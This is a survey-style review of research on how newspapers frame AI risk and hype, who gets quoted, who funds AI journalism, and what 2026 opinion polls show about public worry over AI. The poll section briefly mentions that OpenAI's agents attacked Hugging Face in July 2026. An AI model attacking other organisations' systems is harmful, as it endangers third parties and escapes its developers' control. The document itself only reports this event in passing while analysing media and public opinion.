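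In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, first published in 2022, Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman also found that coverage became more critical over time. They used software to analyze 3,098 articles from about a decade of *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and the technology publications *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. Coverage increased sharply in the mid-2010s. They looked for four kinds of risk: surveillance, biased data, cyberattacks and false information. All four are present harms or misuse, so the risk counts could not have shown a growing fear of losing control of AI.

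Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles about AI in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The number rose from about 2016, peaked in 2019 and then fell, before rising sharply in 2023. They also examined all 208 articles with AI as a central topic from July 2021 to June 2022, a quiet period before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students answered 40 questions about each article. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%.

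Few of these articles contained grand promises, which usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone who was developing the product. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common, and sometimes filled a whole article. "The grand visions of the past are gone", according to a *New York Times* article about Watson, the IBM system that had won a television quiz show in 2011. More than half of the 208 articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, while only five mentioned mass unemployment and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and reporters who used them were usually criticizing hype.

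In 2020, scholars complained to Jennifer Chubb and her colleagues that there were too few stories about ordinary uses of AI. These findings qualify that complaint, since these three newspapers were writing about such uses a year later. The scholars may have had films and novels in mind as well as newspapers, or they may have remembered only the dramatic stories.

### After ChatGPT

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the largest comparison across countries. It covers 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, drawn from a news database and published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 articles that reported harm from AI, summarize each harm and sort the summaries into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

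| Kind of risk | Share of articles reporting harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, election lies |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse images, instructions for weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Carbon emissions, mining for metals |

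Existential risk therefore appeared in roughly 1,200 articles, fewer than 3% of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues collected. The share was this low even though the period included the pause letter, the one-sentence statement on extinction and the first AI safety summit, all of which were occasions to write about the subject.

The order of the top two categories is probably reliable, but the small gap between content safety and existential risk is not. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly with each other, but GPT-4o agreed with them much less often. It did so badly on six of the original 12 categories, including those for ethics, governance and power, that Allaham and colleagues dropped them. In some of the six they kept, more than a third of GPT-4o's labels differed from the researchers', though many of those labels were also plausible. Existential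 risk ranks fifth among these six, and its rank among all 12 is unknown.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). Some of the regional figures appear to rest on very few articles. Among right-leaning outlets in Oceania, 23.1% of articles covered existential risk and 61.5% covered societal risk, which is what 3 and 8 articles out of 13 would give.

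The categories also don't match the three framings. Misuse falls under at least three categories, because election lies count as societal, criminal use of deepfakes as legal, and instructions for weapons as content safety. Present harms are just as spread out. The figures therefore don't show whether newspapers write more about people who misuse AI or about companies that sell faulty products.

The same researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, came closer to an answer with a different codebook in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They analyzed 12,385 articles reporting harm in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, using seven categories from a collection of risks compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). GPT-4o matched the human labels much better this time. The category "malicious actors and misuse" was the most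 common in four of the six countries, and reached 38% of articles in Britain. In the United States and South Africa, socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common. The articles came from the same database and the same months as the 27-country study, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

This codebook has the opposite weakness, because it puts a chatbot's mistakes and the loss of control over civilization in a single category for failures of AI systems, much as Bengio's panel classes both as malfunctions. About 20% of the American articles fell into this category, but it is unknown how many of those were about extinction.

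Allaham and colleagues compared 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets, which they sorted by political leaning using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% of those from left-leaning ones, but the category covered different concerns. In right-leaning outlets, it included the government trying to "make AI woke" or to remove conservative ideas from the internet, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean more concern about hackers and fraudsters. Left-leaning outlets wrote about AI that promoted far-right conspiracy theories. Very few of their articles were about terrorists seeking help with biological weapons, the kind of misuse that security researchers worry about most.

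The discrimination category worked in the same way. It appeared in 36.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets and 24.9% in left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning ones reported that police had wrongly arrested a pregnant Black woman, Porcha Woodruff, after a facial recognition error. When covering failures of AI systems, left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable chatbots, and right-leaning ones about AI that might wipe out humanity. Right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the articles, so a few prolific websites could have shaped the results for that side.

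To map subjects rather than rank risks, Anthis and colleagues built topic models from 371,312 newspaper articles published between January 2018 and June 2024, and from 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts. To keep the models focused, they used only the text within two sentences of a term such as "chatbot", an average of 84 words per article. Newspapers wrote relatively more about components of AI systems, such as smart speakers, while Twitter users wrote relatively more about issues such as European law.

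Existential risk appeared in both the Twitter and newspaper collections, but alongside different words. On Twitter, the topic model grouped "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", words people use when arguing about the idea itself. In the newspapers, the closest group included "doomsday", "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons". This may mean that newspapers covered the subject mainly when somebody campaigned about it, but the inference is weak because a topic model only records which words appear together.

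None of these collections includes articles from 2025 or later, so they leave out newspaper coverage of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the many articles that followed in September.

### Why some studies find hype and others caution

| Study | Sample | What the researchers coded | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | 399 articles, 2009–2018, five US papers | Topics, risks and benefits | Mostly business, slightly more benefit than risk |
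| Zai and colleagues | 1,588 articles, 2020–2022, four countries | Each interpretation of AI and who offered it | Practical progress, mostly favourable |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, 2021–2022, three US dailies | Balance of costs and benefits, grand promises | Mild optimism and little hype |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles, 2022–2024 | Harms only | Societal and legal harms lead |
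| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 articles, 2022–2024 | Harms only | Misuse leads in four countries |

Much of the disagreement comes from timing. Vicsek and colleagues studied coverage from a lull, when self-driving cars were late and Watson had disappointed. By the start of the following year, millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. According to their review of other research, some studies of the months after ChatGPT's release found more emphasis on risk than before, while one still found mostly positive coverage. Most of those studies looked only at headlines or parts of articles, because there were suddenly too many articles to read in full.

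The choice of newspaper matters as much. In the sample of 208 articles, benefits dominated in 58% of those from *The Wall Street Journal*, 38% from *The New York Times* and 29% from *The Washington Post*. The *Journal* also supplied nearly half of the articles. If the three papers had counted equally, benefits would have dominated in about 42% of coverage and costs in about 40%, nearly eliminating the mild optimism. The two studies by Allaham and colleagues have a different bias because they leave out most articles behind paywalls and everything not in English. They therefore provide little evidence about Latin America or about what Indians read in Hindi.

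Researchers also count different things. Those who count every article containing an extravagant promise will find more hype than those who judge each article as a whole, because the promise may be one quotation in a sceptical report. A study that records only harms cannot find optimism. Even if a third of articles reporting harm mention discrimination or privacy, the share across all AI coverage may be different.

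Finally, people define hype differently. Vicsek and colleagues require both extravagantly hopeful language and a rise in coverage, so a single article is not enough. They also exclude warnings of doom, although they acknowledge that other scholars use the term "doomsday hype" for predictions of catastrophe combined with very high expectations of AI's abilities. Zai and colleagues put extravagant hope and warnings of doom in one category, "boon and bane", because speakers in both cases treat AI as almost supernatural. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna would agree with that choice, but someone who thinks superintelligence is likely would not, because they would think a warning can be dramatic without being exaggerated.

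Critics of the industry often use "hype" in another sense, to mean that newspapers let companies decide what is news. Even a calm article that describes a new product accurately and mentions a flaw or two can do this if it quotes nobody outside the company. Vicsek and colleagues would not count such an article as hype, but it would still worry these critics.

### Who gets quoted

Sociologists who study public debate use the word "standing" for being quoted in the news or treated there as someone whose views matter. If an article mentions that robots may replace thousands of workers, a warehouse worker gains standing in it only when the reporter asks what she thinks and prints her answer. People with power, money or fame get standing more easily.

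In the early American study, 65% of articles cited someone from a business, more than twice as many as cited a scientist. The pattern was similar in Britain. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Scott Brennen and two colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute, analyzed 760 articles from six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

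Zai and colleagues looked more precisely at who offers each interpretation of AI. Journalists themselves supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Ordinary citizens and interest groups supplied very few. Of the interpretations that did not come from journalists, business people supplied about 36% and scientists 31%, so scientists were closer to parity with business than Brennen's study would suggest.

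The software's answer to this question was badly wrong. It looked for named people and organisations that were the subject of a sentence, and ranked politicians as the leading voices, with 32.8%, against only 14.6% for journalists. Newspapers name politicians constantly, often with a title that makes them easy to spot, but reporters rarely name themselves in their own articles. People can also be mentioned without having a say. A claim that a certain group "dominates" AI coverage is therefore hard to judge without knowing whether a person or a program decided who was speaking.

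Articles that rely on company sources tend to be more favourable in tone. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product being discussed. They counted university researchers who were developing the product as having a stake, since scientists can also be attached to their inventions. Benefits dominated in 71% of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake, 46% of the 115 that also quoted others, and 12% of the 41 that quoted nobody with a stake.

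The subject of an article may determine both its sources and its tone, so we can't conclude that adding an outside expert turns a favourable article into a critical one. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company, and a reporter investigating a wrongful arrest will call the victim's lawyer. Company spokespeople may also refuse to talk to a reporter who is writing a critical story. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare articles about the same event that used different sources, and Vicsek and colleagues did not have enough articles to do so.

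Reporters can also add criticism that their sources don't offer. In 21% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, drawbacks still dominated because the journalist supplied the criticism. The share was 38% in *The New York Times* but only 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*. A newspaper's habits seem to affect the tone even when its sources all have the same interest, though the numbers of articles are small.

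Articles that quoted activists were the most critical, but only eight appeared in the whole year. Costs also dominated in 63% of articles that quoted politicians or officials and 56% of those that quoted former employees of technology companies, such as Timnit Gebru. Former employees are attractive sources because they have inside knowledge and are free to criticize. A resignation can therefore give a warning credibility that it would lack coming from an outsider, as happened again in September 2026.

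Zai and colleagues found politicians much more optimistic about AI. In the four countries studied, the few politicians who spoke mostly promised progress and economic benefits. But Zai and colleagues coded what each politician said about AI, while Vicsek and colleagues coded the whole article that quoted the politician. A politician might well praise AI in an article mainly about its dangers.

If newspapers quoted more people from outside the industry, they might print more about catastrophe as well as more about bias. In the articles that Zai and colleagues studied, campaigners, citizens and experts outside science were the group most inclined towards apocalyptic views of AI.

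### Reporters and AI professionals on their own work

Content analysts can see what reporters wrote but have to guess why. Brennen and his colleagues addressed that question in a later study of British technology journalism, *Balancing product reviews, traffic targets, and industry criticism* (2021). The three competing demands in its title help explain the counts. Reviewers need early access to products, which companies can grant or refuse. Editors who watch traffic have reason to want a famous name or a frightening headline. Critical stories take longer than reviews or stories written for traffic, and reporters who write them may lose a source.

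These pressures may also explain why newspapers in different countries cover AI so similarly. In the 27-country study, societal risks came first and legal risks second in every region. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the technology industry's influence and a shared idea of what counts as news could make coverage more alike. They did not test this, and another explanation is that English-language newspapers often write about the same American companies.

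Anthis and colleagues interviewed 30 people in 2021 and 27 in 2023, including 13 who took part both times. The interviewees build, sell or manage AI and do not report on it, but the interviews are sometimes useful here too. Many interviewees had trouble explaining their work to others. One data scientist let his relatives believe he was a software engineer, because they knew what that was. If professionals simplify this much for their own families, reporters with limited space and time will have to simplify too.

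The interviewees tended to stress either the benefits of AI or its risks when asked whether it should speed up or slow down, and they seldom weighed one against the other. One man said he "switched off" whenever he heard a word like "catastrophic". Others disagreed about who was responsible for bias, and several blamed the data. The researchers found these English-speaking volunteers through LinkedIn events, so they do not represent the profession. But their answers suggest that reporters who quote insiders will often get one side of the argument from each person and will have to combine the two sides themselves.

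Anthis and colleagues see in this a warning for people who want to slow AI down. If an advocate says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate it, only the first claim may survive several simplifications, and an investor will hear an opportunity. Their best example is a 2023 post in which Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

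### Who pays for AI journalism

The older complaint about AI coverage is that companies influence it. A newer one is that some charitable foundations pay for reporting on AI while also wanting governments to act on AI.

Criticism of donors' influence on AI coverage has focused on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains reporters and pays for them to work in established newsrooms, including *Time*'s. Its donors have included Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funds much of the research on existential risk, and the Future of Life Institute, which organized the open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful AI systems. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that money from such donors has amplified fears of extinction. Tarbell replies that its donors have no say in what its reporters write.

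Editorial independence of this kind stops a donor from ordering or blocking a story, but the donor can still influence which subjects get covered. A foundation that fears superintelligence can pay for ten more reporters on the AI beat without telling any of them what to think, and the public will then read more about the foundation's main concern. The reporters may also hope for another grant. But a newsroom that uses a grant to hire a specialist it could not otherwise afford may depend less on company announcements.

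Donors also pay for reporting on present harms. In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom funded largely by donations, published the best-known investigation of a biased algorithm. It examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. The Pulitzer Center supports journalists who investigate how governments and companies use AI, for instance in surveillance. Objecting to philanthropic money in principle would mean objecting to these projects too. It would be more consistent to ask newspapers to tell readers who paid. *Vox*'s section Future Perfect, which often covers existential risk, told its readers when it accepted a grant from the family foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. It suspended the project the grant funded after his company collapsed in 2022.

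AI companies pay publishers much larger sums. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, for the use of its articles, and *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* made their own agreements with OpenAI in 2025. *The New York Times* has the opposite conflict of interest, since it sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. All three dailies that Vicsek and colleagues studied acquired their financial or legal interest in OpenAI after the sampled articles appeared, so the *Journal*'s favourable tone in 2021 and 2022 cannot be a result of its owner's deal.

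The counts offer only a rough check on the complaint about foundations. If donors hoped to make extinction the main subject of AI news, they had not succeeded by October 2024, when it appeared in about one in 14 articles reporting harm. They could still have influenced a few prominent newspapers whose articles are behind paywalls, and a small number of articles may matter a lot if legislators read them. A better test would compare articles by grant-funded reporters with those of colleagues who cover AI for the same newspaper on an ordinary salary. A similar test for licensing deals would compare a publisher's coverage of OpenAI before and after it signed with the coverage of publishers that never signed.

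## What the public says: opinion polls

Newspapers gave little space to human extinction, at least until October 2024. Yet Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were concerned in September 2026 that AI could threaten human survival. These findings are compatible because the pollsters raised the subject and respondents only had to react. Polls are much better at recording how people answer a question than at showing what they think about unprompted.

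### How a poll can mislead

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, quotes the question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% were "very concerned" and 35% were "somewhat concerned", a total of 73%. Someone who had never considered the matter could still pick one of the four answers, which ran from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all". The words "could potentially" also make it easy to express concern. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may reasonably be concerned about it, and would count towards the 73% alongside people who expect it within a decade. The 38% is therefore a better guide to strong feeling than the total.

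People may also hold an opinion about AI without giving it much weight. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, from May 29 to June 3, 2026. It found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. About 2% did both, so voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more likely to prioritize AI (roughly one in 14) than voters in general.

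Some of these voters may feel powerless, although the title of Jain's piece suggests that they don't care. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who brought up the film *Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A voter who expects no candidate to do anything about AI has little reason to rank it above the cost of living.

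Another possibility is that people make up their answers on the spot. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a check on this, because it interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and again in June–July 2026. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answer was no guide to the second. The correlation for how often people said they used AI was similar, at 0.66. People's opinions were about as stable as their reports of their own behaviour, so most of them cannot have been answering at random.

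### Five surveys of one public

Roser, who founded the website Our World in Data, compared five American surveys from 2026. He included only surveys that chose people at random, mostly by address but sometimes by telephone number. He left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked its own randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

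The five pollsters all asked whether people feel positive or negative about AI, but they worded the question differently. Pew asked whether more AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited, and let them answer "equally" (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Gallup (2026) also offered a middle answer, equal harm and good. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered only more harm or more good (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, released March 2026).

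| Survey | Dates (2026) and sample | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 3,488 adults | More AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% equally both |
| Gallup | May 4–11, 3,270 adults | Harm or good from AI | 39% | 9% | 52% equal |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 19–23, 1,397 adults | Effect on daily life | 55% | 34% | 11% no opinion |
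| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 1,320 adults | Effect on the United States over ten years | 39% | 18% | 35% equal, 8% not sure |
| Ipsos | October 9–13, 2,545 adults | Good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" | Other respondents gave milder answers |

Roser concludes that more Americans are negative than positive about AI however pollsters ask, and the table supports him. The size of the gap is much less certain, since negative answers outnumber positive ones by more than five to one in Pew's survey but by only about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Campaigners and industry lobbyists could truthfully give very different figures for the share of Americans who see AI positively, from 9% to a third. Many people who choose a middle answer evidently pick a side when they have to, and a good number favour AI.

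Different questions can produce different results even within one survey. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3, 57% said the costs of AI outweighed the benefits and 34% said the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026), almost the same split as Quinnipiac found three weeks later. But when asked about their general feelings toward AI, only 46% of the same voters had a negative view and 26% had a favourable one.

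### What worried people in September 2026

Four of Roser's five surveys came before September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. Several pollsters surveyed Americans in the following weeks, when AI was unusually prominent in the news.

Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and agents for 33%, while 12% had no opinion and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. None of the other polls compared fears of misuse and loss of control so directly. More people chose misuse even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier.

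A forced choice shows which worry more people pick, but not how many people have each one. Many of the 52% who chose "humans" presumably worry about agents too, since 73% in the same poll were concerned about human survival. "Humans" could mean terrorists, governments or AI companies. Respondents also could not say that they were most worried about losing a job or about a biased lending program.

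Politico's poll, which Public First conducted online with 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15, asked more directly about extinction. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. The wording probably accounts for much of the difference between this total of 63% and the 27% who thought extinction likely in The Argument's poll three months earlier. Someone who put the risk at 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, could truthfully tell Quinnipiac they were "concerned", tell Politico the risk was "moderate" and tell The Argument extinction was unlikely.

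In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had not much trust (29%) or none at all (45%) in the people who run AI companies, and 24% had some or a lot. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If both polls are right, at least roughly a quarter of Americans distrust these leaders but think their warnings are sincere. Critics who dismiss the warnings as advertising therefore seem to hold a minority view among the public.

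### Hope for science, fear for jobs

The same people often accept part of the optimists' case and part of their critics'. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, 2026, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and many feared for jobs. They were optimistic about scientific advances, but pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

An earlier poll for the same broadcaster, CBS News (2026), shows that these views overlap. From May 13 to 15, pollsters asked whether AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes. Large majorities said yes to each: replacing human workers (78%), giving the companies more power (78%), making scientific and medical advances (71%) and making tasks easier (68%). Since 78% and 71% add up to 149%, at least 49% of respondents must have thought the companies wanted both to replace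 workers and to advance science.

Annenberg's researchers asked about 13 areas of life, some in the spring and some in the summer of 2026. Medical research was the only one in which more people expected AI to do good than harm over the next ten years.

| Area | Expect a positive effect | Expect a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% |
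| The economy | 19% | 38% |
| Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% |
| Privacy and data security | 6% | 69% |
| US competition with China | 5% | 43% |

The public therefore agrees with Dario Amodei about medicine but not with Marc Andreessen about jobs and growth. The answers about China are harder to interpret because a "negative" effect on competition could mean that America would fall behind or that the rivalry would become more dangerous, and 30% of respondents were unsure.

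Fear of job losses is growing. McClain and Park found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. But only 30% of employed people in the 2026 poll were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21%. Most workers expect AI to threaten other people's jobs rather than their own, which may be another reason few voters treat AI as a top issue.

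People's priorities for government also differ from the optimists'. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted from September 24 to 28. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. According to Fortune, only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to say how much innovation they would give up for more control.

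### Slower, but not stopped

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. The share who want it to stop depends heavily on the choices pollsters give them. Of the four polls below, YouGov (2026) came before the events of early September and the other three came after.

| Poll | Dates (2026) | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, for *The Economist* | May 9–11 | AI is moving too fast, about right or too slowly | 71%, 27%, 2% |
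| Politico and Public First | September 13–15 | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for the benefits | 48%, 31% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | AI is moving too fast, about right or too slowly | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30 | Four options, including stopping until someone can evaluate safety, and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

Politico's poll offered a pause but not a slowdown, and 48% of respondents chose the pause. Quinnipiac's offered both, and only 30% wanted to stop. Some of the people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would therefore probably have preferred a slowdown. Choosing the pause also meant agreeing that AI was already good enough, so people who wanted better AI but feared the risks had no suitable answer.

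Support for regulation is higher still. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Hardly anyone opposes guardrails in the abstract, so a question that mentioned a drawback is more informative: 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9% were opposed. People might still answer differently if the drawback were a delayed cure for a disease or a Chinese lead in AI.

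Pollsters can also sway answers by saying who supports a proposal. In 2023 YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", before asking about the pause. It gave them no argument against it. YouGov recognized the problem and then tested three ways of asking about a pause.

This difficulty is extreme in polls about superintelligence, because many respondents need a definition before they can answer. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette at the end of September. The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of those surveyed, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought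 people would keep little or no control over it. A definition that mentioned curing diseases instead of strategy and persuasion might have produced less opposition. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published the firm's survey of 2,000 adults, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025). Campaigners have little reason to publish polls that go against them, so published results may exaggerate public support for their views.

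### Trends over time

The best way to measure change is to ask the same question again. Pew has asked whether Americans are more concerned or more excited every year since 2021, though in the first year it spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs" and added a short definition. These are the percentages who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
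| All adults | 37% | 52% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Overall concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became popular, and has barely changed since. But adults under 30 have become much more worried since 2023, while those aged 50 to 64 have become less worried.

Other poll questions show a recent rise in pessimism among adults as a whole. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and the share giving Gallup a "more harm than good" answer rose from 31% to 39% in a year. These results don't contradict Pew's, because a person can remain "more concerned than excited" for years while becoming more pessimistic about what AI will do.

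The events of early September hardly affected Quinnipiac's measure, which stood at 53% at the end of the month. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, and chance alone can produce a difference of nearly five points between two polls of that precision, so opinion may have shifted slightly in either direction. The warnings from AI leaders may also have made people more worried about humanity's future without changing what they expected from AI in their own lives. The question about human survival would have been the better test, but Quinnipiac did not ask it in March.

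Differences between polls do not always show changes in opinion, because the polls vary in their questions and sampling. In 2023, 54% of Americans said AI would threaten humanity and 31% said it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. The 73% figure from three years later does not show that fear rose, because those respondents were asked how concerned they were rather than whether AI would threaten or help humanity. Likewise, the drop from 71% in May to 64% in September in the share who thought AI was moving too fast may not reflect a change in opinion, because YouGov uses an opt-in panel and AP-NORC a random one. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports the opposite trend for Pew, which found in December that more Americans were worried about AI moving too fast.

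Opinion moved fastest on local data centres. Opposition to new ones in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys, which were four months apart. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to affect the country badly went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of those who opposed a local data centre gave electricity costs as a reason and 64% gave water use, both present harms that people can object to without having an opinion about superintelligence.

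### Party, sex and age

Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In AP-NORC's September survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Politico found a smaller gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious" in a poll from September 18 to 21.

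This division is recent. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* shows that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed. In the meantime, Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president and made AI development a priority. Many people probably judge AI partly by who is in charge of it. The parties' supporters differ much less on regulation, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in the same survey wanting strict rules.

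Neither party has clearly persuaded the public that it can handle AI, although Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on September 29, gave Democrats a lead of 42% to 29% on the issue among registered voters. AP-NORC surveyed all adults at about the same time and found 23% for Democrats and 21% for Republicans. The results probably differ mainly because AP-NORC let respondents say that they trusted neither party, and 39% did. Only 13% of Quinnipiac's respondents volunteered that there was no difference. Quinnipiac also found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, but it did not ask them to weigh this against candidates' other positions.

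Women are more worried about AI than men are. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about it, while 31% of women and 40% of men were at least somewhat excited. The poll asked about concern and excitement separately, so a person could report both.

The most negative age group seems to vary with the question. In Pew's June survey, people aged 65 and over were the most likely to be more concerned than excited. But when Annenberg asked about AI's effect on the country, 47% of adults under 30 expected it to be negative, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Older people may dislike having AI in their daily lives without expecting it to do the country much damage, while younger people may worry more about jobs because they have more of their working lives ahead of them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z, born from 1997 onwards, thought AI would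 reduce job opportunities, compared with 57% of the oldest generation.

Young people were also more worried about extinction. In spring 2023, YouGov found that 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of those 65 and over. The two groups differed less in how likely they thought extinction was. Part of the age gap in concern therefore reflected how much people minded a given risk, or how willing they were to say so, rather than their forecasts.

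### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI by international standards. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited. The share was 50% in the United States and Italy and 16% in South Korea, where most people said they were equally concerned and excited.

Pew has since surveyed 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, September 17, 2026) again found a mixture of concern and excitement, along with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. People outside America therefore also fear for jobs, even if America's general level of worry is unusual.

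Comparisons between countries need more caution than comparisons between groups in one country. Translations of "concerned" may differ in strength, and people in some cultures are more likely to choose a middle answer. People may also picture different things when asked about AI, such as chatbots in one country and police cameras in another. Surveys in dozens of countries usually cover daily life, jobs and trust, so they provide little evidence about whether people outside the United States fear extinction or would support a slowdown.

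### The public and the people who build AI

Frequent AI users are less pessimistic about AI. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 29% expected a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. Using AI may reassure people, but people who dislike AI may also avoid it, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

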